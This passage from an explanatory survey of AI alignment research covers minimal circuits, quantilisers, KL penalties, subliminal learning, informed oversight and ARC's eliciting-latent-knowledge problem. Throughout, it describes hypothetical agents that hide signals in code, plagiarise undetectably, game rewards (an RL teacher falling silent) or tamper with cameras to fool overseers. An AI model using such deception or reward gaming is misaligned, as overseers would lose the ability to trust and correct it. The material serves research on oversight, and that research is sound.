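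A commenter offered a counterexample in which the task is to predict what a person will answer after thinking for n steps, where n can be any number up to k. An obvious circuit chains together k copies of a one-step simulation of the person and adds a selector that reads off the answer at step n. A preference for small circuits favors leaving out the selector, which enforces the time limit, and always reading the answer at step k. The smaller circuit works on the training inputs if the simulated person decides never to use the extra time to change an answer there. On other inputs, the person could use that time for their own purposes.

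One can object that this task asked for a simulation of a person, so naturally the circuit contains someone with goals. The same objection applies to a counterexample about predicting an opponent's moves in a game. These cases refute the claim that minimal circuits are always safe, but they do not show that preferring small circuits would create a daemon in a task that did not already involve one.

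In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argues that they can be if two assumptions hold, and his argument doesn't depend on simulating a person. The first assumption is that for some tasks the smallest circuit does its own machine learning, because storing a learning method takes fewer gates than storing a policy for every situation. The second is that on at least one such task this inner learning produces a deceptive policy. The minimal circuit for that task would then behave deceptively. One reader found this reasonably convincing but questioned whether the search for small circuits is to blame, since the deception comes from the learning inside. If the search itself is harmless, developers might still keep deceptive optimisers out by penalising computation at both levels.

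A later critic disputed the first condition, arguing that search is not the most efficient way to solve the tasks that modern networks face. The critic also noted that gradient descent doesn't select for minimal circuits, since the network's size and running time are fixed in advance and training favours small parameter values instead. This weakens Hubinger's argument as a forecast about real systems, and equally weakens the hope that training would remove behaviour beyond what was intended.

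How well a size penalty removes extra goals depends on how much space those goals need. A commenter guessed that almost none of the size of a human brain comes from encoding its goals, so a brain that did care about spreading its genes might be no smaller. Acting on a hidden goal takes more resources than encoding it, because the system has to plan the harmful action and avoid being caught. A system that mostly waits would save most of those resources.

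Although developers can't minimise a large network, they can reward it for small outputs. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) trains a language model to repair programs that the researchers have deliberately damaged, so that they know the smallest repair. A repair that passes the tests earns

0.1 − e,

where e measures how far the edit goes beyond the required change. If e is above 0.3, the model would have earned more by getting the repair wrong.

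This needs a known correct repair, which ordinary tasks seldom have. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) criticizes measures based on a reference repair because they count every difference as unnecessary, even when the agent has found another valid solution. It judges each part of an edit separately and finds that most of the unneeded code is part of the fix itself, not leftover debugging code. It also tests asking the agent to justify each change before submitting and to delete whatever it can't justify. This may help with carelessness, but an agent that added a flaw on purpose could invent a reason for it.

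During training, rewarding small edits favours an agent that adds nothing over one that adds an extra line, but not over one that does something extra by writing a different line of the same length.

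## Copying a trusted human, and what is lost when the copy is inexact

Penalties and size limits are meant to remove extras from whatever a search for X finds, while imitation avoids the search. If a trusted programmer would never hide a radio transmitter in a cube solver, an AI system that writes exactly what she would have written won't hide one either, even if nobody has thought of that risk.

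People don't always act the same way, so an exact copy takes every action with the same probability as the person in every situation. Every event, including every Y, listed or not, is then as likely as if the person had acted. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky contrasts such a copy with a reinforcement learner that maximises the person's approval and so might do anything that earns it. The copy would keep the person's faults, so if a programmer sometimes writes code that leaks memory, the copy would do so just as often.

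### How a copy can differ from the original

Yudkowsky asks how quickly this protection disappears as the copy gets worse. He thinks it depends on what kind of error the copy makes.

An inexact copy might produce output that is numerically close to the person's. Developers could turn both outputs into lists of numbers and measure the distance between them. Two programs of a million characters that differ in 20 places are very close by this measure, but 20 well-chosen characters might be enough to change the order of memory accesses and send a signal. The measure limits the size of the change but not its effects. Random errors of this size would usually just break the program, but Yudkowsky expects the protection from numerical closeness to vanish quickly if something clever chooses the errors.

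Yudkowsky imagines a copy that behaves exactly as Christiano would with an IQ five points lower. If developers knew that this was the only difference, he thinks they would have a pretty good guarantee against hidden transmitters, because the copy's extra mistakes would almost never add up to a working one. But it is hard to know that nothing else has changed, because a loss function that compares outputs doesn't measure why they differ.

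Finally, a human judge might be unable to distinguish the copy from the person. This protects only against extras that the judge would notice. Yudkowsky says that many of the extras humans can't detect, such as the phone signal, could be lethal.

### Why exact imitation is difficult

Yudkowsky argues that copying someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. A program can beat the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku by finding better moves, but to play so like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference, it has to find the moves he would have chosen, including his mistakes. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because they would need all of the calculator's abilities as well as their own.

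An AI system that passed a demanding version of this test would therefore probably be smarter than any human, at least in the abilities people can show during the test. Yudkowsky thinks a perfect imitator would have to be a superintelligence, because it would have to be able to learn the equivalent of an entire human brain. Other developers might build dangerous systems before anyone could make such an imitator. The imitator's developers would also have to train an untrusted superintelligence before they had the method that was supposed to make AI safe.

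Christiano agreed. He didn't intend to rely on perfect imitation, but hoped to train imperfect copies that would "mess up all over the place" but contain no harmful optimisation. Such a copy would resemble Yudkowsky's slightly less clever Christiano, but could be a lot less clever. To make sure that its errors involved no harmful optimisation, Christiano relied on informed oversight and on searching for situations in which an agent fails badly. He said he would be largely convinced that he was doomed if someone showed that either was impossible.

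### Removing a dishonest predictor

The two had also discussed training a million different predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one would try only to predict faithfully. When the predictors disagreed, developers would ask a real person what they would do and discard any predictor that did badly.

Yudkowsky estimated how many human answers this would take. He imagined people exchanging 10¹⁵ messages, of which an attacker could corrupt any of 10⁹ to change the result. A dishonest predictor could then shift just one millionth of its probability to corrupted outputs. If an honest predictor gives probability p to what the person really does, the dishonest one gives (1 − 10⁻⁶)p. By Bayes' rule, n human samples multiply its odds relative to the honest predictor by

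(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

A million samples cut its relative odds by a factor of about e, to 37% of what they were. Developers need about 7 million samples (1,000,000 × ln 1,000) to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against it.

Among a million competing predictors, some dishonest ones will guess correctly by luck on details of human behaviour that are effectively coin flips. Ten correct guesses, each doubling a predictor's odds, raise those odds by a factor of about 1,000. Roughly one predictor in 1,000 will manage this, or about 1,000 of the million. The real evidence must therefore reach about a million to one to offset this luck and still meet the original requirement. This takes 1,000,000 × ln 1,000,000, or about 14 million samples.

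Each sample is a day of a person's thinking, so 14 million samples are about 38,000 years of work. Yudkowsky suspected, though he wasn't sure, that developers would need this many for each bad predictor. For a million bad predictors, everyone in the world would have to work for nearly five years.

Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions. He didn't give a method, but choosing the samples deliberately might reduce the number needed. Yudkowsky's samples are random, and the predictors agree on nearly all of them. If developers could find a message that a predictor was almost certain to corrupt, one real answer might expose that predictor. But to find such a message, they would have to compare probabilities over an enormous number of possible outputs. Yudkowsky couldn't see how to do this without impossibly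 large tables, though he acknowledged that he might be missing a mathematical trick.

A million predictors also take a million times as much computation as one. Christiano accepted that this was unworkable and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless. He had considered training a single system to stand in for the ensemble but became pessimistic about it, partly because he thought a million predictors would not be enough. He preferred ways of verifying a single system or understanding its internals. His disagreement with Yudkowsky about the number of samples mattered less than it first appeared, because he no longer expected the ensemble to work.

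### Quantilisers

Developers could instead accept an imperfect copy and limit how far the search for X can move away from it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed doing this with a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution D, such as the probability that a person would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by their expected score and chooses at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, a developer could approximate this by drawing 1,000 programs from an imitator and choosing one at random from the ten that solve cubes best.

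Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the fact behind its guarantee. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under D. Dividing their probabilities by q makes them add up to one, so the quantiliser's probability Q(a) of taking any action a satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. The quantiliser's expected harm is

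Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The last sum is the expected harm from following D, so a quantiliser does at most 1/q times as much harm on average, and this bound holds even if nobody knows what c measures. If the base programmer hides some Y in one program in a billion, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will choose such a program at most one time in ten million, even if nobody could recognise the Y.

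In the earlier selection example, 1% of the candidate programs carried a Y that raised their scores. Keeping the top tenth gives Y a share of about 4%, within the limit of 10%. Keeping only the top thousandth raises the limit to 1,000%, which places no constraint on Y because its share can't exceed 100%. The guarantee is useful only if Y's share under D is smaller than the fraction of actions that the quantiliser keeps.

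No method gets a higher expected score than a quantiliser while giving the same protection against every possible kind of harm. All the harm might lie in one action, so a method with this protection must keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. Within that limit, it gets the highest expected score by putting as much probability as possible on the highest-scoring actions, as a quantiliser does.

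A quantiliser is less safe when it makes many decisions in a row. If it makes ten choices, each from the top tenth, the resulting plan can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under D. MIRI notes that Taylor found poor behaviour in repeated games, and that the method depends strongly on how developers specify D. The bound also assumes that the actions the quantiliser discards have no large hidden benefit. For example, a programmer might sometimes make welcome bug fixes that nobody requested, and keeping only her best cube solvers might make such fixes rarer.

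Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks where the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a system could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained only to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers outperformed them. But the quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation only in a task where a simulated robot had to hop. They did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball, the one task in which the guarantee should have held. Carey points out that the quantilisers learned from recorded examples and only approximated the true distribution. Keeping the best tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games left 38 to learn from.

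### Staying close to an imitator

Many developers use a softer limit when they train language models. They begin with a model that imitates human text, then use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(a) is the probability that the trained agent takes action a, and β(a) is the imitator's probability, then

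KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a)/β(a)].

The result is in units called nats. It is zero if the agent and the imitator behave identically, and infinite if the agent ever does something that the imitator never would.

This limit on divergence applies to an average, so it doesn't cap how much more likely each action can become, as a quantiliser does. Suppose an imitator hides a signal in one program in a billion. An agent that hides one in every hundred programs, and otherwise behaves like the imitator, diverges from it by only about 0.15 nats. That agent makes the signal ten million times as likely, while a quantiliser with the same divergence could make it at most about 1.2 times as likely.

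In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify another problem, which is that staying close to an imitator doesn't keep an agent close to the person. Suppose the person never hides a signal in a program, and the imitator does so once in a million programs. The person's divergence from the imitator is about one millionth of a nat, so the imitator looks almost perfect. An agent that hides a signal every time diverges from the imitator by only ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

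They argue that good imitators will often leave an opening like this. Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and gives more weight to those that can be written as shorter programs. One explanation is that the person will go on behaving as before. Another is that they will do so until some new event happens, and then switch to maximising the agent's reward. Both explanations make the same predictions until the event, so past data can't be used to distinguish them.

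If adding the switch takes Δ extra bits, the imitator must give it a weight of at least about 2^(−Δ). An agent can then wait for the event and adopt the reward-maximising behaviour while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total, even if the person would never behave that way. For a 20-bit switch, that limit is about 13.9 nats.

More training data rules out switches in behavior triggered by events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A safe limit on divergence could therefore rise only extremely slowly as developers collected more data. This matters for safety if getting nearly the maximum reward is harmful, for example because the agent gets it by taking control of its own reward.

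To test whether something similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. The reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were usually empty too.

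The agent used much of its allowed divergence on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original imitator's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and above a 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Making the conversation longer didn't make the silence less frequent. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the divergence per word is small, and Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the total divergence.

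This failure was mild and easy to see, unlike a hidden phone signal. It supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, switch an imitator to simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't show that the behaviour with the highest reward is usually simple, which the theorem also relies on. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to test the whole argument.

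They don't blame the choice of KL divergence. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, would let an agent move some probability to the highest-scoring action even if the person never takes it. The agent could do this even if the imitator were perfect.

### An imitator that asks for help

One proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model predicts that the programmer always writes a clean program, and another predicts that she hides a signal in it 10% of the time. The imitator then writes the clean program with 90% probability and never hides the signal. The remaining 10% of the time, it asks the programmer what to do.

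If the correct model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person, and it can't do anything that the person would never do. Cohen and Hutter (2021) developed the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and proved that its requests for help become rare over time. They also proved an upper bound on the probability that it causes events that would have been unlikely with the person in charge.

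Developers also don't have to work out which of a group of untrusted predictors is honest, because an honest model can veto any action by giving it a probability of zero. A dishonest model can force the imitator to ask for help but can't make it act. Someone still has to make sure that the set contains a correct model, and running many models takes a lot of compute. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody knows how to approximate the method with a practical amount of compute, so they haven't tested it experimentally. They are reluctant to endorse using a small ensemble instead when mistakes could be catastrophic.

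### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these methods treat imitation as matching what someone does. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that training one model on another's output can also copy traits with no apparent connection to that output. They called this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They remove any answer that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers and train a "student" on the rest. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than a similar model trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

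Here X is producing similar lists of numbers, and the liking for owls is the unrequested extra. A person who read the lists would find nothing about owls to remove. However, the instructions tell the teacher to put its love of owls into its answers, so the standard experiment does not test what happens when a teacher has an unnoticed trait and no instruction to express it.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the work with 10,000 filtered answers from each teacher. In their most striking example, a Qwen model trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians. A Qwen model trained on the numbers of a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%. A simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's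 numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

The effect was much less reliable than this example suggests. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and weaker when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers. One-digit numbers made the effect stronger, although van der Weijden and colleagues had expected them to carry less information because there are fewer to choose from.

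A short calculation suggests why a teacher and student that start from the same model might share traits. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount v. If J is the matrix that describes how small changes in the parameters change the outputs, their outputs differ by about Jv. One small step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJv, where η is the step size. The product of this movement with v is

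η × |Jv|²,

which is never negative. So the student doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. It may still fail to acquire a particular trait, because being slightly closer to the teacher in its parameters need not change its answer about owls.

This calculation doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs only in its instructions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Camila Blank and colleagues found that such instructions act much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal calculations, and that the student learns a similar vector. It also describes a study that traced most of the transfer to the rare points in the data where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Hiding these points from the student during training mostly removed the effect. Another method recovers a teacher's trait from the data, so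 a signal that a human reader or a simple classifier misses may still be detectable.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. Qwen normally mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time when asked about its favourite animal. After training with one size of add-on, it mentioned them 50.4% of the time if the opening instructions matched those used in training, but only 12.9% if there were none. Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning a fragile way to pass on behaviour.

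*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* contradicts the broad claim in their title. In that paper, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect in a small model when they trained all its parameters instead of using LoRA. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to start with the same parameters, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues. They counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student did. The table gives the results for number lists.

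| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

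The teacher and student therefore don't need to share their starting parameters, but the effect is usually much weaker if they don't. Most of these experiments tested preferences for animals in small models. Tang and colleagues note that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models, the main family they tested, often came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. When they instead trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, they saw transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

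A person and a neural network share no starting parameters, so this problem should affect learning from human demonstrations less. It might affect Christiano's distillation step more, because the teacher group includes copies of the current agent, and the new agent might start from the same parameters. If the current agent had an unnoticed, unwanted trait, removing every visible sign of it from the group's answers might not keep it out of the next agent. The same process could pass on a trusted teacher's good traits, but developers could hardly rely on it, because it varies so much between models and can disappear when the opening instructions change.

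## Detecting an unwanted effect in a single action

In Christiano's scheme, a group built from copies of the previous agent oversees each new agent. This overseer is meant to be more capable than the agent it judges, but while choosing an action, the agent may have come across a fact that the overseer, starting afresh, would never think to look for. Christiano described this problem in a 2016 blog post, and informed oversight is meant to solve it.

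An agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. An overseer B looks at both and gives a score B(x, y), which is A's reward. Let U(x, y) be how good the output really is. The developers want A to make U(x, y) as high as it can, but training favours the highest B(x, y). Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that the two goals coincide if B's estimate of U is good enough that A cannot predict its errors. That is hard to achieve even when B is smarter than A, because A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never has.

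Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* uses Christiano's example of plagiarism. An agent has to write an original critical analysis of a topic, using a library for research. The library is so large that the overseer can read only a small part of it while marking each essay. If the agent copies from an obscure book, it knows which one, but the overseer sees only a good essay.

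Arbital gives an example closer to the hidden phone signal. The agent draws pictures of cats, and the overseer wants none of them to contain a secret message. If the overseer can't tell which pictures contain one, it has to give pictures with and without a message the same score.

### A model with an oracle

Christiano also described a toy model in which A and B can query an oracle, and each job is measured by the number of queries it takes. In a version with 20-bit strings, the oracle O is a function that turns any string into a 256-bit output and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The agent must produce 256 bits that are not O(z) for any 20-bit string z. An honest agent can pick the bits at random, since the chance of hitting a forbidden output is negligible. A cheating agent picks some 20-bit z, queries O once, and submits O(z).

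Both outputs pass a quick check that y has the right length. To be certain that an output is honest, the overseer has to try every possible z, which takes 2²⁰, or about a million, queries. If it can make at most 10,000 queries per output, it will catch the cheat only about 1% of the time, even though that is 10,000 times as many queries as the cheat needed. Each bit added to z doubles the number of queries the overseer needs, while the agent still needs only one.

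The overseer lacks only a small piece of information, z. If a cheating agent revealed z, the overseer could confirm the cheating with a single query. But a cheating agent has no reason to reveal z, and an honest agent has no z to reveal, so the overseer can't tell from silence alone whether the agent cheated.

This lopsidedness doesn't affect every task. Arbital also describes an agent that fills in part of a Sudoku grid. The overseer may be unable to tell whether the entries belong to a valid solution, but if they do, the agent can prove it by showing the rest of the grid, and has an incentive to. A commenter on the article points out that the cat picture has a short proof only if it isn't clean. Realistic tasks have arguments on both sides, and the difficulty is getting the agent to give the arguments against its own work.

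### Getting the agent to explain itself

The overseer could watch the agent's thinking as well as its output. In the oracle model, it would then see z. This requires an agent that the overseer can read. Developers could use only kinds of model that are readable by design, such as short lists of rules, but the strongest present systems are large neural networks, so developers would give up a great deal of ability. Arbital calls for a solution that assumes much less about how the agent works inside.

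Developers could instead train a separate explainer, rewarded for telling the overseer useful things about A's output. The overseer can easily check an explanation that names the copied book. But an explainer that sees only the essay still has to search the same library to find that book. It can do better with access to A's internal calculations if it can interpret them, but interpreting them is the problem it was supposed to solve.

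Another idea is to reward the agent for explaining its action, since it already has information about what it did. It outputs an action y and an explanation z, and its reward is the overseer's score plus w times a measure of how informative z is. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* presents this as a possibility Christiano had raised, along with the reason it fails. When an explanation would lower the score, the agent gets more reward either by withholding it or by choosing actions based on how well they can be explained. The invented numbers below show both failures.

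| The agent's choice | Score | Information | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 4 | Total if w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and conceal it | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copy and confess | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Write honestly and explain | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

Honest work is the agent's best choice only when the weight w is between 3 and 5. Below that range, the agent copies and conceals it. Above it, the agent copies so that it can confess. The developers can't find the range without knowing how well a concealed copy would score. If the honest essay were worth only 2 points, no weight would make it the best choice.

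It might help to split the training signal. The overseer's score would adjust only the part of the network that chooses the action, and the information reward would adjust only the part that writes the explanation. The agent would then gain nothing by choosing an action because of the explanation it allows. However, the developers still have to decide whether the overseer reads the explanation before scoring. If the overseer doesn't read it, the overseer will pass the copied essay. If the overseer does read it, the part that chooses actions scores better whenever the explaining part fails to identify what happened, so training favours calculations that the explaining part can't interpret.

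Saunders proposed changing the overseer over time. The overseer scores each action before reading the new explanation, but it uses all earlier explanations to do so. It rewards an explanation only for information it didn't already have. An agent that finds a deceptive trick gets the most reward by using it and explaining it at once, since it is rewarded for both the action and the explanation. After that, the overseer gives the trick a low score. Each episode is separate, so the agent has no reason to save a trick for later.

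For the cube solver, this would mean that the agent helps write the list of possible Ys. The scheme has to reward each trick once, which is tolerable for plagiarism but less so for breaking into someone's computer. Saunders acknowledges that the agent may also learn to use a trick long before it learns to explain it, and until then nobody can tell that it is misbehaving. An explanation must also apply to a whole class of actions, or the agent can switch to a slightly different trick. Because each kind of explanation is rewarded only once, training the agent to produce good ones becomes much harder.

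### Making the penalty outweigh a small chance of detection

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight* accepts that the overseer will usually miss the cheating, and compensates with a larger penalty. Suppose the library has 1,000 books and the overseer compares each essay with one of them, chosen at random. An agent that copies from one book gains g if it gets away with it and loses P if it doesn't. With a detection probability of p, its expected reward is

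(1 − p)g − pP,

which is negative when P is greater than g(1 − p)/p. If g is 1 and p is 0.1%, the penalty must be above 999. In the oracle model, one random guess at z succeeds about once in a million attempts, so the penalty must be above about a million. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who made the same argument about criminal punishment in 1789.

This result is attractive because an overseer that can only glance at each output can still deter cheating. It requires that some piece of advice the overseer might draw would expose the cheating. Here, the copied book must be in the library. If nobody ever considers radio waves, the chance of detecting the phone signal is zero and no penalty is large enough. Saunders suggests more general sources of advice, such as random locations in a record of the agent's memory, or every possible message up to some length. The second would include any message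 that reveals the cheating, but also messages that wrongly persuade the overseer that a safe action is forbidden.

With penalties this large, even rare false alarms matter. If the penalty is 1,000 points and the overseer wrongly penalizes one honest essay in 1,000, honest essays lose an average of one point each, which cancels a gain of one point.

The agent must also correctly model how the rewards work, which Saunders states as an assumption. An agent that learns only from its own rewards has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 copied essays without a penalty, and training reinforces the copying until the first penalty.

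Another problem arises when the agent isn't sure whether an action is forbidden. Suppose it can write an essay about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. Because so many people have written about Shakespeare, that essay might accidentally resemble ten books in the library, while the essay about the blog post might resemble one. A random check is ten times as likely to find a match for the Shakespeare essay. With a fixed penalty of 1,000, the expected loss is 10 for Shakespeare and 1 for the blog post, so the agent avoids Shakespeare even if that essay would be more valuable. It also learns to prefer actions whose faults, if they have any, are hard to find.

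Dividing the penalty by the actual chance of detection would remove this bias. The penalty would be 100 with 10 matches and 1,000 with one match, so the expected loss would be 1 in both cases. But the overseer would have to know how many matching books there are. Saunders proposes using a low estimate of the chance of detection instead. A low estimate makes the penalty too large, so it still deters any action that the agent knows to be forbidden, but it removes only part of the excessive caution.

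### Why the overseer can't reject what it doesn't understand

All these schemes assume that the overseer has to score actions it can't fully judge. Wei Dai asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't just give a low score to any action whose reason it doesn't understand. That would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but amplification is supposed to raise that level afterwards.

Christiano replied that some actions reliably work although it is very hard to discover why. An overseer that rejects all such actions produces an agent that never uses them. By the time amplification lets the overseer understand them, there will be more sophisticated actions that it doesn't understand. Meanwhile, developers who accept such actions will have more useful systems. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) illustrates this disadvantage with a company run entirely on measurements that are easy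 to check. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, until its code was impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill was gone and its research had stopped.

He also doubted that one can sort actions into those the overseer understands and those it doesn't. Any real action has many consequences the overseer understands and many it doesn't. For example, a security engineer who approves a firewall change understands its purpose but can't list everything the change makes possible.

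Dai then asked whether the agent could attach an explanation, or the overseer could study the same training data. Christiano thought the data help and are one reason the problem isn't obviously impossible. But gradient descent may find complicated regularities that the overseer's method of studying the data would miss. An agent that relies on these regularities can't give a short explanation of its action.

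His example is an agent that protects a computer system and earns a reward whenever its owner seems not to have been attacked. A search for high-scoring actions may find one that disables whatever would have alerted the owner. Dai suggested that the overseer ask how much it would approve of an action if it had thought of the action itself. Christiano answered that someone who works out a plan themselves knows why it should work, unless they got lucky or used a powerful search. A plan that comes out of someone else's search may have been selected because its faults are invisible.

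The overseer has the same weakness whenever it approves an action because similar actions have turned out well before, and Christiano thought it needed to reason this way. Dai remarked that ordinary people run this risk too. Someone with a poor attack detector might try several defences, find one that stops the alerts, and keep using it without realising that the attacks have continued.

Another participant imagined an agent that looks for plans that serve a harmful goal and have a normal-sounding explanation. Dai objected that training would move away from this agent, because a similar one that cared slightly less about the harmful goal and slightly more about approval would score higher. This holds if pursuing the harmful goal lowers the agent's approval. The Y-optimiser in the earlier model, which valued transmission at 0.001 of a point, never accepted a lower score in order to transmit,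 so training created no pressure to change it.

Christiano requires the overseer to know what the agent knows about how good an action is, but not to understand how the agent works. He gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. He thinks it probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't, although it finds the line far more easily than a person could by hand. An overseer that takes ten times as much compute to run as the agent is practical only if it scores fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions.

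### Eliciting latent knowledge

Asking the agent what it knows may not reveal an unwanted effect, because the agent may say whatever pleases the questioner. *Inaccessible Information* describes a model trained to predict what a person, Alice, will say. Its predictions can be checked against what she does say, but to make them the model may have built up a detailed representation of what she is thinking, which nobody can check. If developers train the model to answer the question "Is Alice happy?", it might learn to translate this representation into words, or it might learn to give whatever answer would most please its trainer. Christiano calls the second the instrumental policy. A model that understands its trainer well will do at least as well in training with this policy as by answering honestly, and better wherever the trainer mistakes a true answer for a false one.

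At the end of 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this into a defined problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system controls the doors and other machinery to protect a diamond. A trained predictor takes a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera would show next. People rate these predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video is rated highest.

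Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep a thief out, and another might let the thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Both predicted videos show a diamond on its pedestal, but to predict the second video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, and the problem is to train the system to report it. They restrict the problem to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, where the system's latent knowledge rules out one answer.

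In the first attempt, the developers add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and people can see exactly what happened, and hope that it still answers honestly in hard ones.

The counterexample involves two possible reporters. The direct translator uses the predictor's calculations to find where the diamond is and reports this in human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. In every training case the person is right, so the two give identical answers and training can't distinguish them. In a hard case, the translator reports the theft while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If instead the people who supply the training answers are wrong in 1% of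 cases, the simulator scores 100% and the translator 99%, so training favors the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues approach the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation where it fails. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. The researchers are this strict because they fear that a method suited to present systems could fail soon after systems surpass people, leaving too little time to find another.

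The builder first looks for better training data by having a person operate the vault, try to fool others, and then tell the truth about what they did. If there are 100 flaws in the camera's software, the operator might exploit number 9 while the observers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates an observer now gives wrong answers in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter always answers correctly until the AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

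So the builder has AI assistants teach people new science, using amplification or a similar method, and assumes that the assistants are honest. This should expose the reporter that simulates the thorough observer. The breaker points out that gradient descent may find useful patterns with much less computation than the assistants need to discover and explain them. Matching everything the predictor has learned could then take far more computation than training it did, and developers who used that much would fall behind the others.

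Finally, the builder searches directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best picture for predicting videos might not contain diamonds or robbers. People could use it to predict every pixel and still not know how to say where the diamond is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers this mismatch the core of the problem. *ARC's first technical report* describes the difficulty as learning to map an AI system's model of the world onto a human's.

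Better data therefore doesn't determine which reporter training will find. The other possibility is to make honesty easier to learn. A penalty on computation might favour honest answers, because the instrumental policy has to compute both what is true and what to say. But that policy may also be shorter to describe. Translating an unfamiliar model of the world into human terms could take a complex procedure, while "say what the trainer wants to hear" is a simple one. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of such ways to favour honesty and judged them insufficient too.

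They were still hopeful, and expected that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress or have a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Early that year the Alignment Research Center ran a prize competition for further ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. None of this produced a method that survived every counterexample. A 2026 paper on Anthropic's research blog still gives eliciting latent knowledge as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise.

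### Asking whether an output has its usual cause

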